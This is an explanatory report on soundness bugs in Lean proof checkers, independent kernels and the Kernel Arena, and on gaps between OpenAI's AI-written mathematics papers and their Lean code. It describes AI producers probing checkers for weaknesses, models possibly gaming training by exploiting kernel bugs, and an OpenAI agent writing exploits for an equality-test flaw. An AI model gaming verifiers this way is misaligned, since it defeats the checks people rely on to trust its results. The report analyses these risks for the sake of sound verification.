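Adding more checkers may not solve this. Imagine that on half of all bad proofs every checker gives the same answer, right or wrong, and that on the other half they err independently. Any two of them then have correlation 0.5, and the results look like this:

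| Number of checkers | Bad proofs that all miss, independent errors | Bad proofs that all miss, half shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.005% |

The third and fourth checkers add almost nothing in the right-hand column, because they can't catch the 5% of bad proofs that exploit the shared weakness.

Nobody knows the true correlation between Lean's kernels, and it varies with the bug. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), released on 21 August, describe several more flaws. Together with the two July bugs they give a rough idea of when a second kernel helps:

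| Fix released | What was wrong | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A missing check that only code inside the kernel's process could exploit | Comparator |
| 28 July | The Collatz flaw | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | The answer to whether two expressions are equal could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda, for both known exploits |
| 21 August | A faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted the same false proof |
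| 21 August | Memory corruption in the software that runs Lean programs | Nanoda, or any kernel that doesn't use that software |

Lean4lean had the Collatz flaw but nanoda did not, while the faulty proposition test was apparently in nanoda but not lean4lean. Someone who had picked one "independent" kernel in advance would have been protected from some of these bugs but exposed to others.

### A producer that looks for weaknesses

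These percentages apply to bad proofs that nobody has selected to fool the checkers, such as a careless author's mistakes. They are of little use for a producer that tries to get past the checkers. The two bugs behind the Collatz file had separate origins, and a merely careless proof would almost never have hit both. But a producer that knows of both bugs can build every file to exploit them together. The checkers' verdicts are then no longer independent, and both checkers miss all of its bad proofs.

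The producer also does not need to know the bugs in advance. An AI system can keep submitting new versions, as in the earlier example of ten retries, and learn from the rejections.

Training may create this kind of producer unintentionally. Max and Thomas expect AI companies to train models on Lean by rewarding any proof it accepts, sound or not. OpenAI has reported several kernel bugs that its internal models found, and one of its agents then wrote two exploits for the bug in the equality test. Max points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all of these bugs or whether models stumbled on some while gaming their training.

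De Moura is more hopeful about the Collatz case and concludes that independent kernels still work, since fooling them took two distinct bugs. Each additional kernel does make an attack harder, because the attacker needs a flaw in every kernel that the checker runs, all unpatched at the same time, and the flaws have to work together in one file. But the added difficulty depends on how easily AI can find bugs, and the events of summer 2026 suggest that finding them is getting easier.

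### More kernels, and a public test for them

The Lean team spent August repairing and hardening the kernel. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve such changes. Two, including the Collatz fix, closed flaws that could fool comparator when it used only the official kernel. In October, Lean gained a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. De Moura explains that the command's strictest mode runs all the kernels that come with Lean, plus a version of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

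Outsiders have also been writing kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs each submitted kernel on the same proofs and publishes the results. Breitner counted five checkers in his February update on the Lean chat forum. By late November the arena had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Some are variants of one another, so fewer than 36 are independent.

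The arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. In the November round, 27 entries accepted none and the other nine accepted between one and six. One test, "nested-unused-param", appears to target the Collatz flaw. The official kernel and nanoda now reject that test's proof, but one experimental entry still accepts it.

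A perfect score on the 97 proofs is weak evidence that a kernel will reject other false proofs. No errors in 97 would suggest a false-acceptance rate below about 3% if the proofs were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, but they aren't. Many target particular known weaknesses, and kernel authors can download most of the suite and fix their programs until they pass. The arena is good at stopping old bugs from coming back, but it can't measure how many undiscovered bugs remain.

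### Kernels with a proof

Con-leche and con-ron, two of the kernels that checked the Riemann proof, take a different approach. A formal proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets Lean's expressions as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. "False" is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, whatever the file contains. The formal proof covers even bugs that nobody has thought of, which no collection of test cases can do.

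The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The set theory behind the model is free of contradiction.
- The official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche.
- The compiler and the supporting software, including the library for very large numbers, faithfully run the code that the proof describes.

The second assumption fails only if the proof about con-leche exploits a kernel bug, by accident or design, so it is less worrying in practice than the official kernel's failure in July might suggest. Other kernels can also check the proof. The arena's suite of valid files includes a large one named con-leche, which presumably contains this proof, and nanoda accepts it.

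Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made with AI, addresses the third. Breitner showed that con-ron follows con-leche's checking procedure by using Aeneas, a tool that turns Rust programs into Lean so that people can prove things about them. A bug in Lean's compiler could still corrupt con-leche, and one in Rust's compiler could corrupt con-ron, but the two bugs would be unlikely to make both programs accept the same false proof. The guarantee that con-ron follows con-leche's procedure also depends on Aeneas representing the Rust code correctly.

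Both kernels give up some coverage for this, declining three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones in the arena. Checking is fast enough to be practical, since con-leche gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Lean4lean shows why a partial proof is not enough. Mario Carneiro has been working towards a proof that Lean4lean is also correct, but the proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks that trying to finish that part would have exposed the flaw.

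### Did the system fail?

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) criticizes Lean's design. Lean stores an enormous record of every proof so that a second program can check it, but when the first program failed, the second failed too. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He created the proof assistant Isabelle, and says he isn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own. Lean isn't a special case, since people working with AI had also found bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant, in early 2026.

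Within a month, nanoda rejected both of OpenAI's exploits for the bug in the equality test. But OpenAI's models had already found that bug, so nanoda confirmed the error rather than discovering it.

Paulson also objects that Lean puts too much into the kernel. The kernel accepts complicated definitions directly, whereas logicians traditionally assumed as little as possible and derived the rest. Every extra feature could contain a mistake, and the Collatz bug fits this criticism. Breitner has since built a tool that restates such definitions in simpler terms and checks the restated versions instead. It also catches both OpenAI exploits. This gives Paulson part of what he wants without a redesign of Lean.

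The opposite reading is that openness worked. Kumar's file and the kernel's code were both public, so a stranger could find the fault in three days and the maintainers could repair it in an hour. Lean also stores its proofs, so anyone can run an old one through the repaired kernel and replace a doubtful verdict with a better one, which isn't possible with an expert referee's approval from 2019.

Each reading is right about something different. The repair was excellent, but on 25 July a user could have got a wrong verdict from both the official kernel and a slightly old nanoda, and the speed of the repair doesn't change that. The hour also starts at Gopinathan's report, and people looked closely because the claim was sensational. A false proof of a dull lemma might have gone unnoticed for much longer. On Xena, Buzzard rejects both the view that Lean code makes a paper definitely correct and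 the view that, after the soundness bug, Lean verification tells us little. The second view doesn't account for how specific these bugs are. A false proof has to exploit one of them, and updating the checking software can rule out the known ones.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a worse case will follow. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw takes 48 hours or more to find. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI, but thinks that people will notice. Exploits tend to break easily. The Collatz definition, for example, fails when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code and compiles it, and a program could run that test on every definition in a file. He is less confident when the exploit is in a very large file, since language models can easily produce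 100 million lines.

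## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: partial checking at scale

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Dozens of people hurried to check the Riemann proof, but that was a single theorem, and no one could check 722 manuscripts at that pace. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each built around an open problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

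OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released results on roughly 9% of them. The size of that pool matters for any result that no computer has checked. If the selection process wrongly passed just 1% of the more than 3,600 failed attempts, about 37 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be wrong. The 1% is hypothetical, but it shows that a fairly careful filter can still let through many errors when most attempts fail.

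### What came with the manuscripts

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company released Lean code for many of the proofs and promised to add more as it became available. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten results, the same ten that had summaries of the model's reasoning.

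Those summaries can help a checker. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and compared some summaries with the finished papers. One paper concerns the Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe charged particles moving in the electromagnetic fields they create. Its summary contains a warning that a theorem cited from the literature does not by itself supply certain estimates, but the paper presents those estimates as proved. Lean code for this paper covers that step, so a reader could settle the matter by compiling it. Most of the release, however, has neither a summary nor Lean code for its main result.

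One topology manuscript relies on a calculation with 23,384 unknowns, but Xie found no code for it, even though the manuscript has a section on reproducibility. Anyone who wanted to check the calculation would have to write a new program.

OpenAI's README file for the repository warns that some results without Lean code may contain errors and that verification varies from result to result, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). The repository's catalogue of Lean proofs gives the review status as "unchecked", which means that no person has reviewed the code, although Lean may still have accepted every line. When Xie consulted the catalogue in October, it left out three of the surveyed results that had Lean code, including one on the number π.

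### Four figures for the formalised share

Published figures for how much of the release has Lean proofs range from 22% to 45%. Buzzard gives two on Xena, Leech and colleagues a third, and the French news site Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) a fourth. They count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 45% (Buzzard) | Papers with any Lean code at all, out of 722: about 325 | 12 November |
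| 290 (Buzzard) | Theorems with Lean code, whether or not the code states the paper's main result | 12 November |
| 42% (Leech and colleagues) | Problems with a complete Lean certificate, apparently out of 372: about 156 | 10 October |
| 162, or 22% (Actu Alt Plus) | Manuscripts whose main result has a Lean proof, out of 722 | 8 October |

The last two rows reflect about the same number of Lean proofs. These proofs cover 42% of the problems but only 22% of the manuscripts, because a problem often has several manuscripts, of which perhaps one has its main result in Lean.

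Buzzard's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. He found that the code for around 38 of his 290 theorems did not state the main theorem, which leaves about 252, many more than 162. OpenAI may have added proofs in the intervening month, or Buzzard may have counted theorems in companion papers separately. Either way, "45% came with Lean code" does not mean that Lean has confirmed 45% of the headline results.

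### Lean code for another theorem

The 38 mismatches are 13% of Buzzard's total. His example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture is about local rings, algebraic objects that describe a geometric shape close to one point. Each local ring has a multiplicity, a number that roughly measures how far the shape is from being smooth at that point. Lech conjectured that the multiplicity never goes down when a local ring is extended to a larger one in a certain well-behaved way. The paper claims to prove this without restriction, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which isn't Lech's conjecture, though Buzzard calls it an impressive achievement.

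Nothing here suggests that the paper is wrong or that OpenAI misled anyone. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never said the code proved the main theorem, and he suspects that it published while some formalisations were unfinished. But a reader who sees "Lean" next to a paper called a proof of Lech's conjecture will naturally assume that the Lean code proves the conjecture.

Running comparator would not correct that reader's misunderstanding. Members of the Lean community wrote the challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis, but the Lech file is in OpenAI's own folder of comparator challenges, so OpenAI wrote both the statement to be proved and the proof. A pass would show only that OpenAI had proved the statement as it wrote it.

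Other mismatches are subtler. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects that the code for a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture in topology, also misses the main theorem. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript about a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made by gluing triangles together. The manuscript's Lean version omits the requirement that the complex be two-dimensional, as OpenAI's notes on the file acknowledge.

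Such an omission can make a theorem stronger or weaker. Dropping "two-dimensional" from a theorem about every two-dimensional complex gives a more general theorem, which implies the original. But if the original theorem is that a two-dimensional complex with some property exists, dropping the condition gives a weaker theorem, which a three-dimensional example could satisfy. Qiu and colleagues count both changes as mismatches, though someone who only wants to know whether the paper's theorem is true can accept the more general version.

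### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and announced the withdrawal in the repository's public change history. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

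People found errors in 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%. The true share is probably higher, because they had only four days and some manuscripts run to nearly 200 pages. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign, so similar errors could remain in the results without Lean proofs.

A public history is better than silently replacing a file, because people who read or cited a paper on 6 October can find out that it has changed. It helps less if they didn't note which version they read.

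### When an unchecked paper relies on another

The withdrawals also show how errors spread, since three papers were withdrawn because of one wrong sign. Xie traced the dependencies of a related result, on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, and found that it did not cite the withdrawn paper on "abelian eightfolds". But other papers in the same family use the Hodge result, so an error in it would affect them.

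Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals has a longer chain. Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists, but the question for fractions stayed open. A single equation such as y² = x³ − 2 may be easy to settle (x = 3 and y = 5 works), but the problem requires one method that gives the right answer for every equation.

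OpenAI's 62-page manuscript claims that there is no such method for fractions either. It supposes that there is one and uses it to build a method for whole numbers, which the 1970 theorem rules out. Given an equation, the construction runs two searches side by side:

1. The first tries whole numbers one after another and stops if it finds a solution.
2. The second puts a series of questions to the supposed method for fractions. If the equation has no whole-number solution, one of these questions will eventually reveal it.

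One of the two searches must stop, and that decides the equation. The hard part is proving that the second search always stops when it should.

The manuscript has no Lean proof and relies on two others from the same release, one on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture and one on elliptic curves. Xie describes both as unverified, so someone who reads all 62 pages and finds no mistake has shown only that the theorem holds if the other two papers are right. They would also need to say which versions of those papers they meant. Leech and colleagues link to a copy of the elliptic-curve paper in a folder dated 7 October, the day after the release.

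Suppose each of the three papers has a 90% chance of being correct. If their errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That chance is higher if the papers tend to be right or wrong together, and reaches 90% if they always are. Correlation has the opposite effect on checking, because two checkers with the same blind spot are worse than two independent ones. If one of the papers is wrong, the theorem is unproved again, but it may still be true.

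Lean makes this kind of dependence visible. A Lean proof about Hilbert's tenth problem could not simply cite the other two papers. Its author would have to prove their results in Lean, add them as axioms, which would appear in the proof's list of axioms, or state them as assumptions in the theorem. Either of the last two options would make the theorem explicitly conditional on those results.

Some papers in the release are better supported. Four cite the release's result that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That result has a Lean proof, and its nine-line statement uses Mathlib's own zeta function. Leech and colleagues report that outsiders have also rerun the check. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies the result for the zeta function itself.

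### Statements that need thousands of lines

Few theorems can be stated in nine lines using only terms already in Mathlib. The Hodge conjecture is about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. Stating it requires the "cycle class map", which assigns to each smaller shape the feature it produces. Mathlib doesn't have this map, and building it is part of why the formal statement Buzzard mentions needs 10,000 extra lines. A mistake there could change the problem completely. For example, if the map accidentally produced every feature, the conjecture would be trivial.

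No proof of the Hodge conjecture exists, so a checker has to find such mistakes by reading. For Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups, Buzzard could at least treat the proof as evidence that the definitions were correct. The definitions make up only about 2% of the more than 250,000 lines that the file containing the statement imports from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library.

The proof is good evidence that faulty definitions haven't left groups out of the classification, but it can't show that they haven't let extra ones in. Under one direction of the classification, every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition left one of these groups off the list, this statement would be false, and no sound kernel would accept a proof of it. If a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the statement would still be true but weaker, and it would be trivial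 if the list included every group. Only a reader, or a separate proof that everything on the list belongs there, can rule out extra groups.

Software can at least show people what to read. Qiu and colleagues cite a tool called Lean Compass, which was used on the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion. From 227 linked definitions and results, it picked out the 14 that a person needs to examine to judge the theorem's meaning.

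### How often statements go wrong

Mistakes in formal statements are common even when experts write them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains human-written and human-reviewed formal statements of the main theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. AI models then found mistakes in the formal statements for 11 of the 50 papers. In seven other cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

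AI-written statements can do better, at least in a favourable setting. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared 494 of the system's statements and definitions with the 20 source papers and found that 21 (4.3%) had changed the meaning, although Lean had accepted them all. If the same rate held for the roughly 252 OpenAI theorems that appear to state the right result, about 11 would be subtly wrong. That is a guess, because OpenAI's model is different and much of its mathematics is harder to state.

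An AI model searching for those 11 would probably raise mostly false alarms. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 examples from 18 Lean projects, asking whether the code matched the mathematics. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time. At that accuracy, it would misjudge about 44 of 252 statements. Its score may also be too high, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the first version of the answer key, and the two models may share some mistakes. A person reviewed only the cases GPT-6 Astra was unsure about. A model is still a good way to decide what an expert should read first. The Annals project used its AI audits this way, and people went through every finding.

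### What outsiders have checked

Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of the October release by early December. Buzzard wrote on 12 November that the checks had not been done systematically, though he had no reason to think any would fail. The larger studies had other aims. Xie compared some statements and arguments with their sources but compiled no Lean code. Qiu and colleagues excluded OpenAI's repositories from their benchmark because the repositories lacked a traceable development history, which suggests that the public list of changes doesn't record how the Lean code was developed.

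Aryal (2026) carried out what is probably the largest independent rebuild, compiling 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects against a single version of Mathlib for *Studying proof data with proof theory*. This is useful evidence that the code builds, but it does not show whether the Lean statements match the papers. Aryal's purpose was to measure the structure of the proofs.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a method for a fuller audit. It takes a paper and a Lean repository and looks for the code that corresponds to each result. A language model judges whether the statements match, while an ordinary program traces whether the proof is complete. Keeping these checks separate would have exposed the problem in the Lech case, where the proof may be complete but the main theorem is missing.

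### Proof as a social process

An audit of this kind would still leave most of the proofs unread. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to formal proofs of computer programs for this reason in their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. A long machine-made proof goes through none of this. In their view, a proof that nobody reads gives little reason to believe the result, even if a computer reports that the proof is valid.

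Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) applies a milder version to the October release. Its author, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. His example is that a line and a circle can meet in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third will fail and see why, while a certificate gives the conclusion without that experience.

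Aryal's measurements give the objection some support. Intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of the OpenAI proofs he studied, compared with 13% in Mathlib. People usually introduce an intermediate claim because it saves work or makes the argument clearer, so many of those in the OpenAI proofs would be little help to a reader.

The objection is weak as an argument about truth, though, when a proof checker is involved. Readers can easily miss a wrong sign on page 140, while a kernel checks every step. Lean had not checked any of the three withdrawn manuscripts. There are also too few readers to get through 722 manuscripts in any reasonable time, and they are more useful checking the statements and definitions, where a kernel can't help. Mathlib's definitions are trustworthy largely because many people have read, used and corrected them, which is the process DeMillo and Lipton described.

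The argument is much stronger as a claim about value, and some of Lean's leading users accept a version of it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They cite a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof with AI in February, but the original team found that cleaning up its code took more trouble than starting again, so they wrote a new one, with plenty of help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so a certificate of its truth added little. A certificate is worth more for most of the October results, because they answered open questions.

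Avigad and colleagues want a coordinated effort to build a comprehensive, high-quality library of formal mathematics. AI systems would write formal proofs as they worked, Lean would reject invalid steps, and mathematicians could generalise the results and connect them with others. They warn that a lousy formalisation is worse than none. They call the mathematics in the October release astonishing, but criticise its "remarkable disregard for readers" and say that many papers differ from their Lean files in subtle or significant ways. Buzzard is one of the co-authors, so this does not independently confirm his count of mismatches. Their plan would be slower than publishing whatever compiles, but a library would make later checking less work. Once experts have agreed on a definition of the cycle class map, every later paper about the Hodge conjecture can use it, and its checkers have 10,000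 fewer lines to read.

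## Navier-Stokes and other disputes over whether a formal proof matches the paper

In the Lech case from the October release, OpenAI's Lean code proved a different theorem from the paper's. The mismatch is subtler in the company's most famous result, on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had solved the problem, then published a paper and Lean code. The code proves the paper's theorem, but parts of its argument differ from the paper's.

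The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. The abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a flow that does this at any positive viscosity, starting from rest and with bounded kinetic energy. The abstract doesn't mention a force, but a fluid at rest needs one to start moving, and the paper's last main section is about that force.

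*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the Lean code at about 230,000 lines and describes the forced problem as less interesting than the unforced one, and probably much easier. However, Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Millennium Prize problem, and it allows a smooth outside force in a proof of blowup. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the prize. Credit is also disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

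### Two estimates that differ

OpenAI describes its Lean repository as a formalisation of the results in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds at least two differences between the repository and the paper. It gives the exact version of the code examined, so anyone can look up the same lines.

One discrepancy is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each. Given a smooth function F of this kind with average zero, the lemma solves

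(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

and bounds the solution φ. To control the derivatives of φ up to order m, the paper uses those of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The reason becomes clear when one writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂):

1. If F has bounded derivatives up to order r, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times |k|^(−r).
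2. Solving the equation divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division costs one power of |k|.
3. Differentiating m times costs another m powers.

With r = m + 4, each wave is therefore at most a constant times |k|^(−3). The number of frequencies at distance about n from zero grows in proportion to n, so the total behaves like the sum of n × n^(−3) = 1/n², which is finite. With only m + 3, the total would behave like the sum of 1/n, which is infinite. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative than m + 4, so its total behaves like the sum of 1/n³, which converges faster than the sum of 1/n².

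These steps, done by hand, confirm the paper's estimate, so the mismatch doesn't hide an error here. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F. But F has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof establishes the main theorem using the weaker version.

The other discrepancy is in the proof that the flow is unique, which rules out a second flow under the same force that never blows up. The argument takes two solutions and shows that their difference, w, is zero. At equation (10.19) it bounds the effect of the pressure at distances of about R from the centre. Write B for a measure of the size of w out to that distance and A for a measure of how steeply w varies there. Up to a constant, the bounds are:

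- **Paper:** (1/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
- **Lean:** (B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)

The last terms agree, since 1/R times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4). The other terms differ, and Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. Every term in both bounds contains at least one factor of 1/R, so both shrink at large distances as long as A and B don't grow too fast.

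The paper gets its bound by citing a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators, but this requires an extra derivative, which is where A comes from. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at "almost every" moment. The repository also contains a third version of the estimate, which compiles in Lean but is apparently never used by the main theorem. Someone who finds a paper's lemma in a repository therefore has to check that the main proof depends on it.

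### The theorem and the written argument

A correct Lean proof establishes the theorem even if its argument differs from the paper's, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct. At these two points, however, the argument Lean checked is not the one in the paper. The three mathematicians expressly make no claim that the written proof is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but that goes further than the mathematicians' evidence, since both of their examples are steps inside the proof.

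They use a toy example to show how a wrong written proof can be paired with a correct Lean proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked ChatGPT-6 to write the argument in Lean, and it returned code that compiled but used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An author who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original argument was correct.

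When an AI writes a Lean proof from a written one, the usual method makes it likely that the reasoning in the two will differ. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. No step in this process checks whether the reasoning still matches, and if the written proof has a gap, the AI can finish only by finding another proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then check the translation and compare it with the written proof.

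The difference matters to people who want to use more than the final theorem. A mathematician who needs Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives can't rely on Lean for it. OpenAI could fix this by proving the sharper version in Lean or by changing the paper to m + 5.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue more broadly that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding for every program whether it eventually stops. Their argument is about a method that would work on every possible text, so it is little guide to how hard it would be to match one paper with its code. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no program can solve the halting problem.

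Their examples suggest that looking for mismatches takes fairly little time. ChatGPT-6 described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. They told it in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, which could have led it to agree, but a reader can confirm both discrepancies by comparing the text with the code. Confirming them was slow, and the authors present only two. They predict, based on a preliminary look, that OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations will also contain substantial mistranslations.

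Many people will see the Lean code long before anyone has studied the paper. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Buckmaster both used Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. In November Alpöge posted a proof of blowup without a force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that nobody had yet checked the proof independently and that its numerical part was not public. Until that part is available, compiling the Lean code can't confirm the whole proof.

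### The Connes conjecture, and who checks a challenge

A month before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI faced a more serious objection. It had just released ten results in mathematics and computer science with Lean code, produced by an early version of its Astra model. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but gave no figure for problems the model failed to solve. One of the ten results was a counterexample to the Connes rigidity conjecture.

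The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of symmetries that one can combine and undo. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if the groups have two properties:

- **ICC:** every element z other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements gzg⁻¹ for g in the group.
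- **Property (T):** if the group acts by rotations on a space, possibly of infinite dimension, and almost fixes some vector, then it fixes some nonzero vector exactly.

OpenAI's 37,000 lines of Lean construct two groups with the same algebra and prove that both groups have both properties. The next day J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas responded that one of the groups has neither property. The fullest account is *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* by 梦晨 (2026). Its headline describes a mathematician refuting the result within 24 hours. In September theHigherGeometer shared Nielsen's abstract, in which he calls the disproof invalid and says the conjecture is still open.

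The argument about ICC concerns a "central" element, one that commutes with every element of the group. If z is central, then gzg⁻¹ = z for every g, so z has only one conjugate. A group with a central element other than the identity therefore can't be ICC. Nielsen traced the proof of ICC through lines 31,430 to 31,610 of OpenAI's file. He argues that the lemmas there are about a related object, obtained through a duality, and don't directly cover the central element in the original group.

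According to 梦晨, Nielsen allows that the lemmas might still cover every element of the final group, depending on how two parts of the construction fit together. He did not independently establish whether the other, "twisted" group is ICC. He also accepts that OpenAI's code may correctly prove everything it states, and offers three possible explanations for the conflict: the code may use a nonstandard definition of property (T), the proof may cover only part of the group, or the group in the code may not be the one in OpenAI's accompanying notes.

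Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compile. Lean therefore appears to have accepted both that a group is ICC and that it isn't. A sound kernel can't accept both about the same group under the same definition, so if the kernel worked properly, either the two files are about different groups or they define the properties differently.

Nielsen, or anyone else, could make a more decisive challenge by importing OpenAI's file and trying to prove that, in the group from its main theorem, some element other than the identity has only finitely many conjugates. Such a proof would either contradict OpenAI's proof or show that the file's definition of ICC is wrong. If the objection applies only to the group in the notes, then the notes are wrong but the counterexample may be fine.

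No specialist in this area appears to have published a verdict on the objection, so the headline is premature. Someone other than the challenger has to check the objection, as with any other claim. A specialist need not read all 37,000 lines to do this, and could start with the definitions of ICC, property (T) and the algebra in the main theorem. Checking those would test the first of Nielsen's explanations.

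### Posted before anyone compiled it

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six manuscripts and a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a sphere can be mapped to the sphere by a smooth map whose inverse is also smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses y = x³ as an example of a smooth map whose inverse is continuous but not smooth, because the graph of the inverse is vertical at zero. A sphere is "exotic" if no smooth map from it to the ordinary sphere has a smooth inverse.

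杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that the manuscripts run to about 465 pages and take two approaches. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. Others count "monopoles", which are solutions to certain equations from mathematical physics. The Lean proof also counts monopoles, but 杨 reports that OpenAI describes the proof's route as different from the companion papers'. The proof therefore seems to use the same main tool as some of the manuscripts without following their text. According to OpenAI's notes, the Lean proof also leaves out several of the manuscripts' claims, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

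OpenAI acknowledged that it had not run Lean or comparator when it added the code to its repository. An outside site called Is it solved? compiled the main theorem the next day. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reports that the compilation took 74 minutes and found no "sorry" and no axioms beyond Lean's usual ones. According to the site's record, no person had reviewed the code, and this was not a full check with several kernels.

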